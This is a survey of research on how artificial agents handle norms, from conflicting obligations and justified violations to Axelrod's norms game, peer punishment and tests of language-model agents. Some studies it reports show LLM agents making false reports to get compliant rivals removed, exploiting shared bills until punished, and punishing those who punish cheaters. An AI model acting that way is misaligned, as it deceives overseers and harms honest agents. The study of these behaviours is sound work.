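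Participants judged whether skipping the queue was acceptable, how it would affect the people involved, and how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in that situation did the same. The last rating correlated most strongly with their verdicts on acceptability. That question tests whether someone is claiming a privilege they could not grant to everyone. However, people who already disapproved of an action may have predicted worse results from it, so the correlation does not prove that they reached their verdicts by considering what would happen if everyone did it.

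Under this test, a driver may speed to hospital, because emergencies are rare enough that the roads would remain almost as safe if every driver in one did the same. Speeding just to get home fails, because the limit would mean little if every driver in a hurry could ignore it.

### When two norms conflict

Sometimes an agent cannot obey one norm without breaking another. *Coco* (Ajmeri, Jiang and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Bob, who has to be at work during working hours but also has to take Alice, a child in his care, to her doctor within three hours if she falls ill. Alice then falls ill while Bob is at work.

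The program Coco stores each commitment with the person who owes it, the person they owe it to, what triggers it, what it requires and the deadline. A separate rule specifies that caring for a sick child *dominates* being at work, so it takes priority when the two conflict. Bob can therefore leave work to care for a sick child and still count as compliant. Without such a rule, Coco finds more than one solution and the conflict remains unresolved.

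It is less clear whether Bob has violated anything. Ajmeri and colleagues write that someone can violate one commitment and still comply with the whole set, but under their formal definition, no one can violate a dominated commitment. The difference matters if violations have consequences, because Bob may still have to make up the lost hours even if he broke a norm for a good reason.

Coco also allows Bob to break commitments unnecessarily, because it treats two commitments as conflicting if he cannot fulfil both at the same moment. If his shift ended in an hour, he could finish it and still get Alice to the doctor in time, but the program would let him leave immediately.

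### Ranking violations by severity

Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, rank norms by how serious it is to break them. In their example, a drone, a helicopter and patrol boats protect a harbour under five norms:

- A drone must always monitor the restricted area.
- If no drone is monitoring it, a helicopter must do so.
- If an unauthorised boat appears, somebody must intercept it.
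- If nobody intercepts the boat, somebody must report it to headquarters.
- Drones should not reveal their location.

The most serious violations are failing to intercept a boat and failing to report it. Leaving the area without a helicopter when no drone is watching comes next. The other two violations are the least serious.

Suppose an unauthorised boat appears and only the drone can intercept it. If the drone keeps monitoring and reports the boat, the team breaks one norm, because nobody intercepts. If the drone intercepts while the helicopter monitors, the team breaks two, because no drone is monitoring and the drone has revealed its location. Gasparini and colleagues' method still ranks interception higher. It ranks one outcome above another if each norm broken only in the first is less serious than some norm broken only in the second.

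Fines could lead to the opposite decision. If the fine were 10 for failing to intercept and 6 for each of the two minor violations, intercepting would cost 12 and the drone would let the boat through. Gasparini and colleagues consider it a fallacy to add up violations like this. They compare severity levels to document classification, where revealing one secret document is worse than revealing any number of documents at a lower level.

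An agent can also break a minor norm now to avoid breaking a serious one later. When the drone sees the boat, it could keep monitoring and rely on the helicopter to intercept. Nobody breaks a norm if the helicopter does so, but otherwise the boat may get through unintercepted and unreported. The drone can prevent that worse outcome by intercepting immediately, though this is certain to reveal its location.

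The planner deals with the most serious violations first and then reduces minor ones as far as it can without making the serious ones more likely. This strict priority could make a drone reveal its location a thousand times to reduce the chance of missing a boat by one in a million. Adding up the severity of all violations would avoid this, but it could also let many small violations outweigh a disaster. A designer therefore has to decide which mistake is worse. The tests by Gasparini and colleagues do not help with this decision, because they measured how quickly the planner found good plans, not whether people would agree with its priorities.

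### What an agent owes after a violation

Two of the harbour norms apply only after somebody has broken another one. If no drone monitors, the helicopter must, and if nobody intercepts the boat, a report is required. Logicians call these *contrary-to-duty obligations*. Gasparini and colleagues cite a rule that a holiday cottage must have no fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. A white fence is better than a red one but worse than no fence, so painting the fence white does not cancel the violation.

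Such obligations are surprisingly hard to express in logic. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) discusses a puzzle known as Chisholm's paradox, using three rules for a manager:

1. The manager ought to review the budget.
2. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval.
3. If she does not review it, she ought not to submit it.

Suppose she does not review the budget. The third rule then implies that she ought not to submit it. But she still ought to have reviewed it, and a reviewed budget ought to be submitted, so in a simple logic it may also follow that she ought to submit it. The 2025 paper avoids the contradiction by requiring obligations to be consistent with the facts. Since she has not reviewed the budget, only the duty not to submit it remains.

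A contrary-to-duty obligation, which arises from a violation, can also fall on someone other than the violator. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a "notified body", an organisation with official duties under the act. If it fails to fulfil its obligations, the authority responsible for it must restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) gives the simpler example of a duty to punish a thief, which arises only if he steals.

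These obligations limit how an agent may break a norm on purpose. Bob may leave work to help Alice, but he should probably let his employer know.

### Reasoning from the values behind a norm

Ranking norms works only if somebody has listed and compared them in advance. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, want agents to handle unforeseen situations by considering what a norm is for. For example, a rule against vehicles in a park protects the people there, so keeping an ambulance out when one of them has a heart attack defeats the rule's purpose.

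In their method, each action may promote or demote certain *values*, such as safety or progress. An agent ranks these values by importance. Bench-Capon and Modgil call this ranking an *audience* because it determines which arguments the agent finds persuasive.

They apply the method to a British driver who finds a stationary obstacle in the left-hand lane while another car approaches in the right-hand lane. Both cars can stop safely. The results depend on what both drivers do:

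| Driver's action | Effect on values |
|---|---|
| **Continue or slow down** | The car hits the obstacle, which demotes the driver's progress and safety |
| **Stop** | Demotes the driver's progress |
| **Move right, and the other car stops** | Demotes only the other driver's progress |
| **Move right, and the other car continues or slows down** | A head-on collision demotes both drivers' progress and safety |
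| **Drive onto the pavement** | May demote the safety of pedestrians |

Moving right would promote progress but endanger safety, so the driver now has an argument for it and an argument against it. An argument defeats another only if the agent ranks its value at least as highly as the other's. If the driver ranks safety above progress, the safety argument defeats the progress argument and the driver stops. If the driver ranks progress higher, the safety argument fails, and the driver moves right and hopes that the other car will stop.

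If no car is coming, moving right no longer endangers anyone, so it is the better option in both rankings. The method can also be used to choose how to break the rule. Moving into the empty lane is better than driving on the pavement, where there might be pedestrians.

The example is a little artificial, because many people would say that the rule about keeping left already lets drivers pass a parked car. The method is also crude because it does not account for how strongly an action promotes a value, so a driver who always put safety first might refuse any journey that carried a slight risk. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave degrees of promotion for future work, though they mention that the driver could calculate expected values instead.

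A designer also has to decide where the ranking comes from. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest learning rankings from court decisions and moral stories, but these sources can conflict. In Aesop's fable, an ant that worked all summer puts justice above a grasshopper's life when it refuses to share its winter food, because the grasshopper spent the summer singing. In the parable of the prodigal son, a father puts mercy above justice when he takes back a son who has wasted his inheritance.

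Bench-Capon and Modgil oppose settling such disagreements by giving every agent the same ranking. This would impose the designer's moral views on a multi-agent system, and in a human society it would produce a conformist culture. Different rankings may also suit agents to different roles. But Bench-Capon and Modgil consider some rankings unacceptable. If the ant had asked the grasshopper to sing for payment and had food to spare, they would reject a ranking that let the ant refuse to pay.

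On the road, however, differing priorities can be dangerous. A driver who puts progress first relies on the oncoming driver to be less reckless, and if both put progress first, they may crash. It therefore seems sensible to require all drivers to put safety above progress, but let them differ on matters that affect others less.

### Four types of disobedience

An authority that sees a violation does not know the reasoning behind it. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore propose that the authority sort deliberate violations, which they call disobedience, into four types. The table compares them.

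| | Direct violation | Justified exception | Civil disobedience | Trolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Example** | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care | Activists post banned images of breasts to promote cancer checks and breastfeeding | A rich owner's car always speeds, to show that the law does not apply to the owner |
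| **Wish to be seen** | Prefers to hide | Indifferent | Wants to be seen | Wants to be seen |
| **Attitude to the sanction** | Hopes to avoid it or thinks the gain is worth it | Expects the authority to waive it | Accepts it | Wants it |
| **Reasons offered** | Perhaps an explanation, but no justification | A justification for not being punished | An explanation of why the rule should change | None |
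| **Authority's response** | Punishes, and checks whether monitoring needs to improve | Records the violation and waives or reduces the sanction | Punishes, but also records the protest and considers changing the rule | Punishes and ignores the case when reviewing the rule, but may review the sanction |

Civil disobedience is useful to the authority because it can reveal that a rule no longer suits the people it governs. Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* that even if a system's norms match its members' values, the match will not last, because members come and go and their values change.

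Slavkovik and colleagues also describe how an activist might choose between obeying, posting secretly and protesting openly. The activist compares the options in pairs. Each reason for an option has one weight for supporting that option and another for counting against the alternative. In their example, the reasons for open protest have a total weight of 5 against obeying, while the reasons for obeying support it with a weight of only 4, so the activist rejects obeying. This result is fragile, since lowering the 5 by one point would make obeying acceptable too.

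The authority's procedure has three stages: monitoring, classification and response. It works as follows:

1. The authority records the event and determines which norms applied and whether the agent broke any of them. If information is missing, it tries to obtain it.
2. It checks any reason that the agent offers. The reason must be relevant, fit the agent's account and not contradict reliable evidence. If the agent offers a valid justification and the policy allows a waiver, the case is an exception.
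3. If not, the authority considers the other types. A valid excuse, such as not knowing about the norm, makes the violation unintentional. Civil disobedience requires a public protest, a valid explanation and a willingness to accept the sanction. Trolling requires that the agent offer no reason and show signs of provocation and of wanting the sanction. Everything else is a direct violation.
4. The authority applies the response for that type. If new evidence changes the classification, it records the change.

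When norms and sanctions are separate, as in the design by Yan and colleagues, excusing the taxi with the sick passenger doesn't erase the violation from the record. If the same emergency keeps recurring, somebody reading the records can see that the limit may need an exception.

Direct violation is a catch-all category, so it can include agents who meant well. Suppose the taxi mistakenly believed its passenger was having a heart attack. If medical records contradict its justification, the procedure treats it like a taxi that lied. An anonymous whistleblower could also fall into this category, because civil disobedience requires a public protest. Slavkovik and colleagues acknowledge that whistleblowing is different and leave it out of their design.

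They have not tested the design empirically, arguing that a toy system for one narrow domain would teach them less than conceptual analysis. This may be true of the categories, but analysis cannot show how often an authority would mistake a protester for a troll or believe a false justification. The design also assumes that the authority makes no mistakes, so it gives agents no way to appeal.

### Will agents just excuse themselves?

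An agent that can make exceptions may make them whenever it would benefit, or its designers may make them on its behalf. Singh and Singh (2023) mention in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems* that Tesla announced an "assertive" driving mode in which a car might roll through a stop, although traffic laws generally require cars to stop completely.

Reasoning about values does not necessarily prevent this. Bench-Capon and Modgil say that it is not morally good to put a minor value for oneself above an important value for someone else, so the ant may not let the grasshopper starve for the sake of its own pleasure. But once they add justice to the ant's values and rank it above the grasshopper's life, the ant can refuse to share its food. The refusal may be fair, since the grasshopper chose not to work. But refusing also lets the ant keep its food, so a selfish ant would have a strong reason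 to claim that it values justice.

One reply is to make agents give reasons that others can examine. Singh and Singh propose three tests, based on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. If a driverless car says that it crossed to the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision, one can ask:

- Was a collision really about to happen?
- Did the car believe that it was?
- Was crossing sensible in the circumstances, or did the car risk several head-on collisions to avoid a minor one?

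Unlike the procedure of Slavkovik and colleagues, these questions distinguish an honest mistake from a lie. They also exclude some selfish reasons. A bank employee who breaks the lending rules to earn a bonus may be truthful about that motive, but it is not an acceptable reason in that context.

Courts have long examined reasons in this way. Singh and Singh describe the 1910 American case *Ploof v. Putnam*, in which a man tied his boat to a stranger's dock to protect his family from a storm. The dock owner's employee untied it, and the storm destroyed the boat and injured the family. The Vermont Supreme Court held that necessity justified using the dock. The man could not easily have made up the storm as an excuse.

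Reasons are harder to check when they depend on motives. Singh and Singh imagine a volunteer who overstates a poor client's income on a loan application. They reject this if it helps the client buy an unaffordable house, but accept it if it makes up for the bank's bias against minorities. Many people would object to the false statement in both cases, and a volunteer who wanted to please the client could claim to be correcting for bias. Asking what would happen if everyone did the same doesn't fully solve the problem either, because an agent can describe its situation so narrowly that hardly anyone else shares it.

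A second reply is that somebody else can review the decision afterwards. This protects the norm only if the reviewer rejects enough false excuses. The taxi driver gains 10 by speeding and is deterred by a 20% chance of a fine of 100. If reviewers believe 60% of false excuses, the expected punishment drops from 20 to 8 and the driver speeds. The authority could reject more excuses, but it would then punish more honest drivers who could not prove there was an emergency. It could also impose a larger fine for false excuses, but this would frighten some honest drivers too.

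Review also comes too late to undo serious harm, and its outcome may not settle whether the agent was right. Singh and Singh suggest that a protest's success can show afterwards that it was valid. They also discuss the boxer Muhammad Ali, who refused to fight in Vietnam. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction in 1971 because the draft board had given no reason for refusing him an exemption, so the decision did not establish that his protest was justified.

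The third reply is to require violators to accept the sanction. An activist who accepts losing an account to protest a rule probably cares about changing it, since a selfish person would gain nothing by doing so. This test works only if the sanction hurts the violator more than the violation benefits them, so it fails for a millionaire who likes to speed and can easily pay the fine.

One could apply the same idea to emergencies by fining every speeding driver, whatever the reason. Nobody would gain by inventing an excuse, and most people would still pay 100 to save a passenger's life. But they might hesitate if they could lose their licence, especially if the passenger was a stranger. Bench-Capon and Modgil similarly point out that the threat of punishment can discourage agents from breaking a norm even when they should. Automatic sanctions therefore seem reasonable when they are small, but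 severe ones need a reviewer who can waive them.

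## Who does the punishing, and what keeps the punishers honest?

Many systems have no central authority to impose sanctions, or lack the resources for one that watches every agent. The agents then have to punish one another, but each may prefer to leave that to the others.

Suppose a driver speeds every evening down a street with ten households. Stopping him is worth 1 to each household, but the household that confronts him loses 2 from the unpleasant argument. The street gains 8 in total, but the household that confronts him ends up with −1 and the other nine get 1 each. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) calls this a second-order dilemma, because trying to solve one cooperation problem creates another.

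### Axelrod's norms game

The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986). Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt his programs and described how they work in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2005).

In the *norms game*, each of 20 agents gets a chance to defect in every round. Before deciding, it learns the probability, *S*, that any given agent would see it. *S* varies at random between 0 and 1. Each agent has two traits, which also range from 0 to 1. It defects if its *boldness* is higher than *S*. Its *vengefulness* is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen. The payoffs are:

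| Event | Agent who acts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| **Defecting** | +3 | −1 for each of the other 19 |
| **Punishing a defector** | −2 | −9 for the defector |
| **Punishing a non-punisher** (second game only) | −2 | −9 for the non-punisher |

If nobody defects, everyone gets 0. If everyone defects and nobody punishes, each agent gets 3 − 19 = −16 per round.

Whether a player gains by defecting depends on how vengeful the others are. Suppose *S* is 10%. If all the others punish every defection they see, a defector can expect to lose 19 × 10% × 9 = 17.1, far more than the gain of 3. If each punishes only one in seven of the defections they see, the expected loss is about 2.4, which is less than the gain.

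Punishing is harder to justify. An agent loses 2 each time it punishes, while an agent that does not punish loses nothing and benefits just as much if defectors disappear. An agent that punishes one defector still does better than the defector, who loses 9, but an agent that punishes five loses 10 and does worse than any of them.

The traits of Axelrod's agents change through selection rather than through these calculations. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave two copies of themselves, the least successful leave none, and the rest leave one, with occasional random changes. Traits that help agents succeed therefore spread. At first, boldness declines because vengeful agents punish it. Vengefulness then becomes rare because punishing also hurts the punisher, and boldness returns.

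Axelrod ran the game five times for 100 generations each. According to *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, two runs ended with almost total boldness and no vengefulness, and the other three with little boldness and varying vengefulness. Axelrod concluded that the norm would usually collapse in the long term. Five short runs were weak evidence for this, but when Galan and Izquierdo ran the game 1,000 times for up to a million generations, the norm almost always collapsed.

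### Punishing those who fail to punish

Axelrod's second game adds a *metanorm*, which requires agents to punish those who fail to punish violators. If an agent sees a defection and does nothing, each of the 18 agents other than these two may notice the failure to punish, again with probability *S*. An agent's vengefulness now also determines how likely it is to punish a non-punisher.

This gives agents a selfish reason to punish. If all the others are fully vengeful and *S* is 10%, an agent that ignores a defection can expect to lose 18 × 10% × 9 = 16.2, but it would lose only 2 by punishing. The norm against defecting became established in all five of Axelrod's runs. He concluded that metanorms can prevent defections if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

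Galan and Izquierdo got the same result after 100 generations, but when they ran the simulation longer, the norm usually collapsed. The initial conditions made no difference in the long run, because random changes can eventually turn any population into any other.

The norm can collapse because it deters defection so well. Once boldness is low, agents defect only when few others are likely to see them, so few will see who failed to punish. If *S* is 1%, an agent that ignores a defection can expect to lose only 1.62, which is less than it would lose by punishing. Forgiving agents therefore do better, and as they multiply, ignoring defections becomes safer. If nobody defects at all, vengefulness has no effect on payoffs and can drift downwards by chance, so the next bold agent may go unpunished.

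Surprisingly, when Galan and Izquierdo raised the gain from defecting from 3 to 10, the norm survived in almost all runs. The greater temptation led agents to defect when others were more likely to see, so agents who failed to punish were also easier to catch.

Other changes made the norm collapse sooner. When random changes to agents' traits were a tenth as frequent, the traits could drift further between changes. Three other ways of choosing which agents to copy, which seem as reasonable as Axelrod's, also gave substantially different results. When an agent punishes a non-punisher, both agents lose payoff. The norm collapsed quickly when Galan and Izquierdo divided both losses by ten, which they consider more realistic. People may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, for example, but they seldom grumble as much at those who didn't complain about the lateness.

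Axelrod's first conclusion therefore stands, but the second holds only for a limited time or under particular assumptions. One such assumption is that a single trait makes agents punish both defectors and non-punishers. According to *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, if the two traits are separate, the willingness to punish non-punishers evolves away, because this punishment also burdens the agent that does it while benefiting everyone. A further rule that punished agents for tolerating non-punishers would have the same problem. A designer could link the two traits in their own agents, but not in agents that belong to somebody else.

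### How many punishers are enough?

A norm may not need everyone to punish violations. Savarimuthu, Purvis and Purvis (2008), in *Social norm emergence in virtual agent societies*, simulated a park with 100 visitors, half of whom dropped litter. Littering was convenient for the litterer but slightly harmed everyone. Only some of the non-litterers punished litterers, who stopped littering after a number of punishments that varied by agent. Any agent whose score fell from 100 to 50 switched to the other behaviour.

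When punishing lowered the punisher's score by 0.01, everyone stopped littering if 25% or 50% of the non-litterers were punishers. With 10% punishers, littering declined at first, but the punishers began to litter once their scores fell to 50, and everyone else followed. With 25% punishers, the norm succeeded when punishing lowered the punisher's score by 0.1, had mixed results at 0.5, and failed at 1. Savarimuthu and colleagues conclude that informal norms work best against small offences that can be punished with little loss to the punisher.

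Another experiment added a newspaper that reported how dirty the park was. When litter exceeded a set level, the other non-litterers could join in, each with its own probability of punishing. With only 10% regular punishers, the park now became clean at a cost of 0.1. The newspaper brought in more agents to share the cost of punishment but did not lower that cost.

When the number of punishers is fixed, it may be better for them to avoid neighbourhoods where few agents cooperate. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (2025) compares two types of punisher on a network. One type punished more heavily where most neighbours already cooperated, and a few survived. The other punished more heavily where few neighbours cooperated, spent its resources on determined defectors and died out.

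How much a punishment harms the target relative to the punisher also matters. Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight language-model agents share restaurant bills, so each was tempted to order an expensive meal at the others' expense. Some had instructions to punish those who did, and "moralists" also punished non-punishers. Agents could switch to the strategy of someone doing better. When a punishment took three or six times as much from the target as from the punisher, strategies that punished took over. When the researchers let the model decide how much each lost, the strategy that took over was to order expensive meals until punished.

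The experiment had only six simulations of ten meals each. The agents followed their assigned strategies perfectly, so the results show which strategies spread, but not whether a language model would choose to accept a loss to punish someone.

### Hints and emotions as sanctions

Frowning at a violator takes much less effort than fighting one, so agents might avoid the second-order dilemma by using milder sanctions. In *Noe*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) simulated 400 agents who had to queue for food at a shop. Agents sanctioned queue-jumpers in one version, and in another they also felt and expressed emotions. An agent could feel guilty for jumping the queue, and other agents' anger made it give more weight to the bad consequences of a violation in its next decision.

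Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, simulated a pandemic among 100 agents, with a norm that infected agents should stay out of public places. Healthy agents could force violators into quarantine. In some versions, they could also express emotions, state the norm and the penalty in a message, or give a hint, such as acting coldly. The hint made the violator feel guilty and warned of a possible penalty. Their system with hints is called Nest.

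| Reaction to violations | Agents keeping their place in the queue | Infected agents staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 22% | 61% |
| **Sanctions or forced quarantine only** | 88% | 96% |
| **The same plus emotions** | 99% | 95% |
| **The same plus messages** | Not tested | 95% |
| **The same plus hints** | Not tested | 99% |

In the queue, emotions mainly made agents learn faster. Agents with emotions established the norm after about 100 steps, compared with 1,500 for those with sanctions alone. In the slower group, queue-jumpers exploited agents who had already learned to wait, so more agents starved under partial compliance than when hardly any complied. An average of 169 starved in that group, compared with 54 in the group with emotions and 82 where nobody sanctioned anyone.

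The pandemic figures are harder to interpret. With hints, 2% of agents died, compared with 20% with quarantine alone, but far more agents also got vaccinated (94% compared with 37%). The difference in staying at home was small and probably explains little of the difference in deaths. A hint also carried more information than an emotion or a message because it was both a sanction and a warning, so part of its advantage came from that extra information.

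Neither simulation shows that gentle sanctions can replace harsh ones. Forced quarantine remained available alongside the hints, though agents hardly ever needed it. Agents also lose no payoff by reacting to a violation, so the second-order dilemma does not arise. Both simulations assume that agents express their reactions honestly, but agents who lose little by sanctioning may sanction people who have done nothing wrong.

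### When agents punish the wrong people

Some people punish cooperators. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) describes experiments with sixteen groups of participants, many of whom punished others for contributing to a common fund. In some groups, this cancelled out the benefit of punishment. Cooperators were punished more harshly in places with weaker norms of civic cooperation and weaker rule of law. Cooperators also become less willing to punish when the target can retaliate.

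A version of Axelrod's game played by language models produced similar behaviour. In *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*, Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) had seven GPT-4 agents take a test on which they could cheat for about 30 extra points. All the agents then learned who had cheated. While discussing the results, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another.

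Ten of the trials used agents instructed to be very bold and vengeful. In two of these, almost everyone cheated, and the other agents punished those who punished cheaters because they thought the punishers were disrupting order. In two more, a cheater retaliated after an honest agent punished another cheater. Horiguchi and colleagues call punishing the punishers a kind of metanorm, but it is nearly the opposite of Axelrod's, since it protected violators from punishment. The instructions to be vengeful probably contributed, so the trials are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents would do this.

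Punishing the punishers to keep them honest can backfire. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) simulated an institution that could penalise defectors, agents who punished peers, agents who rewarded peers, or any combination of these. Penalising only defectors worked best. Penalising only the peer enforcers never improved cooperation, because they were cooperators and had been keeping defectors in check. A better remedy would penalise dishonest enforcers without discouraging honest ones.

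### Letting agents report one another

One compromise is for agents to report violations and for a central system to impose the penalty. Language-model agents may prefer this arrangement. In the 30 trials in *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents that deliberated about rules never proposed paying to punish one another and left every penalty to an overseer or to the simulation itself.

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Yaowen Ye and Jacob Steinhardt test several systems of this kind in three competitive environments. Marketing agents post about products and compete for the votes of simulated users. Pairs of chatbots answer the same request, and the one users prefer gets a point. Fishing agents share a lake whose fish stock can collapse. The norms come from real policies, such as Meta's advertising standards, and ban things like deceptive claims and overfishing.

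The first two environments had 16, 32 or 64 agents, and the third had between 4 and 20. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every setting eight times. Half the agents had harmless training or friendly instructions. The other half had training on unrelated harmful material, such as bad advice, or instructions to win aggressively. Agents could report one another, and the penalty was removal.

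The simplest system removed every agent that was reported, and some agents used it against rivals that had broken no norm. When half the population had the harmful training, compliant agents in marketing and the chatbot contest disappeared almost as fast as violators.

In the fishing environment, agents with the same training reported mostly real violations. They did so out of self-interest, because another agent's overfishing reduced the stock they depended on, and not because they respected the rules more there. Agents told to win aggressively, however, made false reports that soon removed most of the population.

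To make the system more robust, Ye and Steinhardt first had a small language model check each report before anyone was removed. This helped in every setting, but an agent whose report failed the check lost nothing and could try again. Next, they removed anyone who made a false report, which treated an honest mistake as severely as a campaign against a rival.

Their remaining systems keep a record of each agent's reliability:

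*reliability = (2 + accurate reports) / (3 + accurate reports + false reports)*

A new agent starts with a reliability of 2/3. The system checks an agent's behaviour when the combined reliability of the reports against it reaches 2/3, so a new agent's report is enough by itself, but a report from an unreliable agent needs support from others.

With this formula, an agent can hide false reports among accurate ones. Ye and Steinhardt therefore make each false report count for more than an accurate one, and for more than the previous false report. If the first counts as 3, the second counts as 6 and the third as 9. The table compares this with two simpler rules.

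| Agent's record | All reports count equally | False reports count triple | Penalties escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No reports** | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **9 accurate, 1 false** | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| **5 accurate, 5 false** | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| **10 accurate, 10 false** | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| **90 accurate, 10 false** | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

An agent with five accurate and five false reports would need to make six more to trigger a check. The last row shows a possible drawback, which is that an honest agent that is wrong one time in ten keeps its influence at first but gradually loses it. This matters little over 15 rounds, but a system that runs for years might need to let old mistakes expire.

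### Did the remedy work?

Ye and Steinhardt compared the systems by measuring the shares of violators and compliant agents each one removed over the rounds. They combined these into a score on which 1 is no better than removing agents at random. When both removed violators at the same rate, their best system removed compliant agents about half as often as the simplest one.

The first three columns of scores below are for populations in which half the agents had the harmful training. The last is for a chatbot contest in which half had explicit instructions to misuse reporting.

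| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing | Chatbots told to misuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Remove anyone reported** | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| **Check every report** | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.36 |
| **Also remove false reporters** | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 6.83 |
| **Track reliability** | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.62 |
| **Track reliability with escalating penalties** | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.83 |

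The system with escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and agent type. In 8 combinations, it also needed less checking than the system that checked every report. But it was slower to remove violators in some settings, because a false report only reduces an agent's influence, and other agents have to report the violator before the system removes it.

When agents made false reports constantly, removing them immediately worked much better. Immediate removal scored worse than chance in the ordinary chatbot contest, where it removed compliant agents because of honest mistakes and errors by the checker. In the fishing environment, where the agents with harmful training were already reporting accurately, escalating penalties did worse than the plain reliability score. A designer who knows what kind of misuse to expect could therefore choose a more specialised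 system, but escalating penalties seem the safest choice otherwise.

All the improved systems depend on the checker, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive it. They also used another language model to classify agents as violators, and it agreed with a more expensive model on 81% to 89% of agents. Their scores measure which agents the system removed, not whether the threat of removal made any agent comply.

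### Predicting the punishers

When other agents do the punishing, an agent deciding whether to comply has to predict what they will do. In the norms game, if each agent has a 10% chance of seeing a defection (*S* = 10%) and the other 19 agents punish every defection they see, a defector has an 86% chance of being punished at least once. If they each punish one in seven of the defections they see, the chance falls to 24%, even though the norm, the penalty and the number of witnesses are the same. An agent that expects others not to punish therefore has a reason to defect, but its expectation may be wrong if a newspaper has just persuaded them to punish.

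The agent also has to consider whether complying would protect it. The earlier rule for deliberate violation assumed that agents who comply are never punished. If they sometimes are, it becomes:

*violate if the gain is greater than (chance of punishment after violating − chance of punishment after complying) × the size of the punishment*

The taxi driver in the earlier example gains 10 by speeding but keeps to the limit when 20% of speeding trips lead to a fine of 100, because speeding adds 20 to the expected fines. If false reports from rivals led to fines on 12% of trips within the limit, while the figure for speeding trips stayed at 20%, speeding would add only 8, so the driver would speed. If false reports raised both figures by 12 percentage points, speeding would still add 20 and the driver would still comply, though some of the fines would be unfair.

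Removal can weaken the incentive to comply further. A marketing agent that expects rivals to have it removed within a few rounds, whatever it posts, has little future income to protect. If a deceptive post would win more votes now, a selfish agent has good reason to publish it.

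## How do language-model agents respond to norms and punishment?

The programmers of earlier normative agents decided how to represent a norm and how much a fine should matter. A language-model agent usually receives a norm as text, often in its *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions. It has also learned from human writing about following and breaking rules, so it may comply with a norm even when the prompt gives it no reason to. It need not maximise any payoff, even one stated in the prompt. If its behaviour departs from Becker's rule, it may have miscalculated, or it may not have been comparing gains and punishments at all.

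### Recognising a familiar norm

An agent can only weigh a norm that it recognises. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested how well five models that process both text and images recognise norms. It used six short stories about each of five everyday norms, such as knocking before entering a room and not littering. In some stories a character complied, with or without praise. In others a character violated the norm and met with silence, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last type of story, a bystander also punished people who had failed to react to the violation. The models answered eight questions about each story, and then about a comic-strip version of it.

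The models did better with text than with pictures. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL answered more than 96% of the questions about the written stories correctly, but all five models had difficulty with complex norms, such as the metanorm in the last kind of story. GPT-4o came first in both formats, though it may have helped that it had written the stories and drawn the comics. These are older models. The norms are also so familiar that a model could know them from its training, so a community's private rules would be a harder test.

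### Learning a norm that nobody explains

*NormGym* places a newcomer in a simulated café, shop or similar setting with between five and nine other agents. The newcomer has an ordinary task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community also has a hidden norm. Whenever an agent breaks it, a red cross appears on that agent for everyone to see, and the newcomer loses reward for each cross it receives. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that no model can know them in advance. They fall into four families:

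- **Access** norms restrict where agents may go, for example which door they may leave by.
- **Procedure** norms restrict how or when an agent may act, for example by allowing it to move only on certain turns.
- **Coordination** norms depend on where other agents are. They prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- **Allocation** norms govern shared resources, for example which seats each social group may use.

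The newcomer acts and watches for 200 steps, then takes its final belief about the norm into new episodes. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer completes the whole task without a violation. The shortest route always involves a violation. The table shows success rates in the setting where the newcomer learned the norm.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms |
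|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% | 55.3% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% | 24.0% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm** | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% | 90.7% |
| **Best human performance** | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% | 88% |

Four smaller open models succeeded in at most 3.3% of episodes. The human figures cover 25 of the norms and count only the best performance on each, so a typical person would probably score lower. Claude Opus 5 still succeeded 51.3% of the time in unfamiliar settings.

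Most of the difficulty is in working out the norm. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 56% of episodes when it had to infer the norm, but in only 9% when it knew the norm from the start. The stronger models' beliefs about the norm improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then hardly at all, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned.

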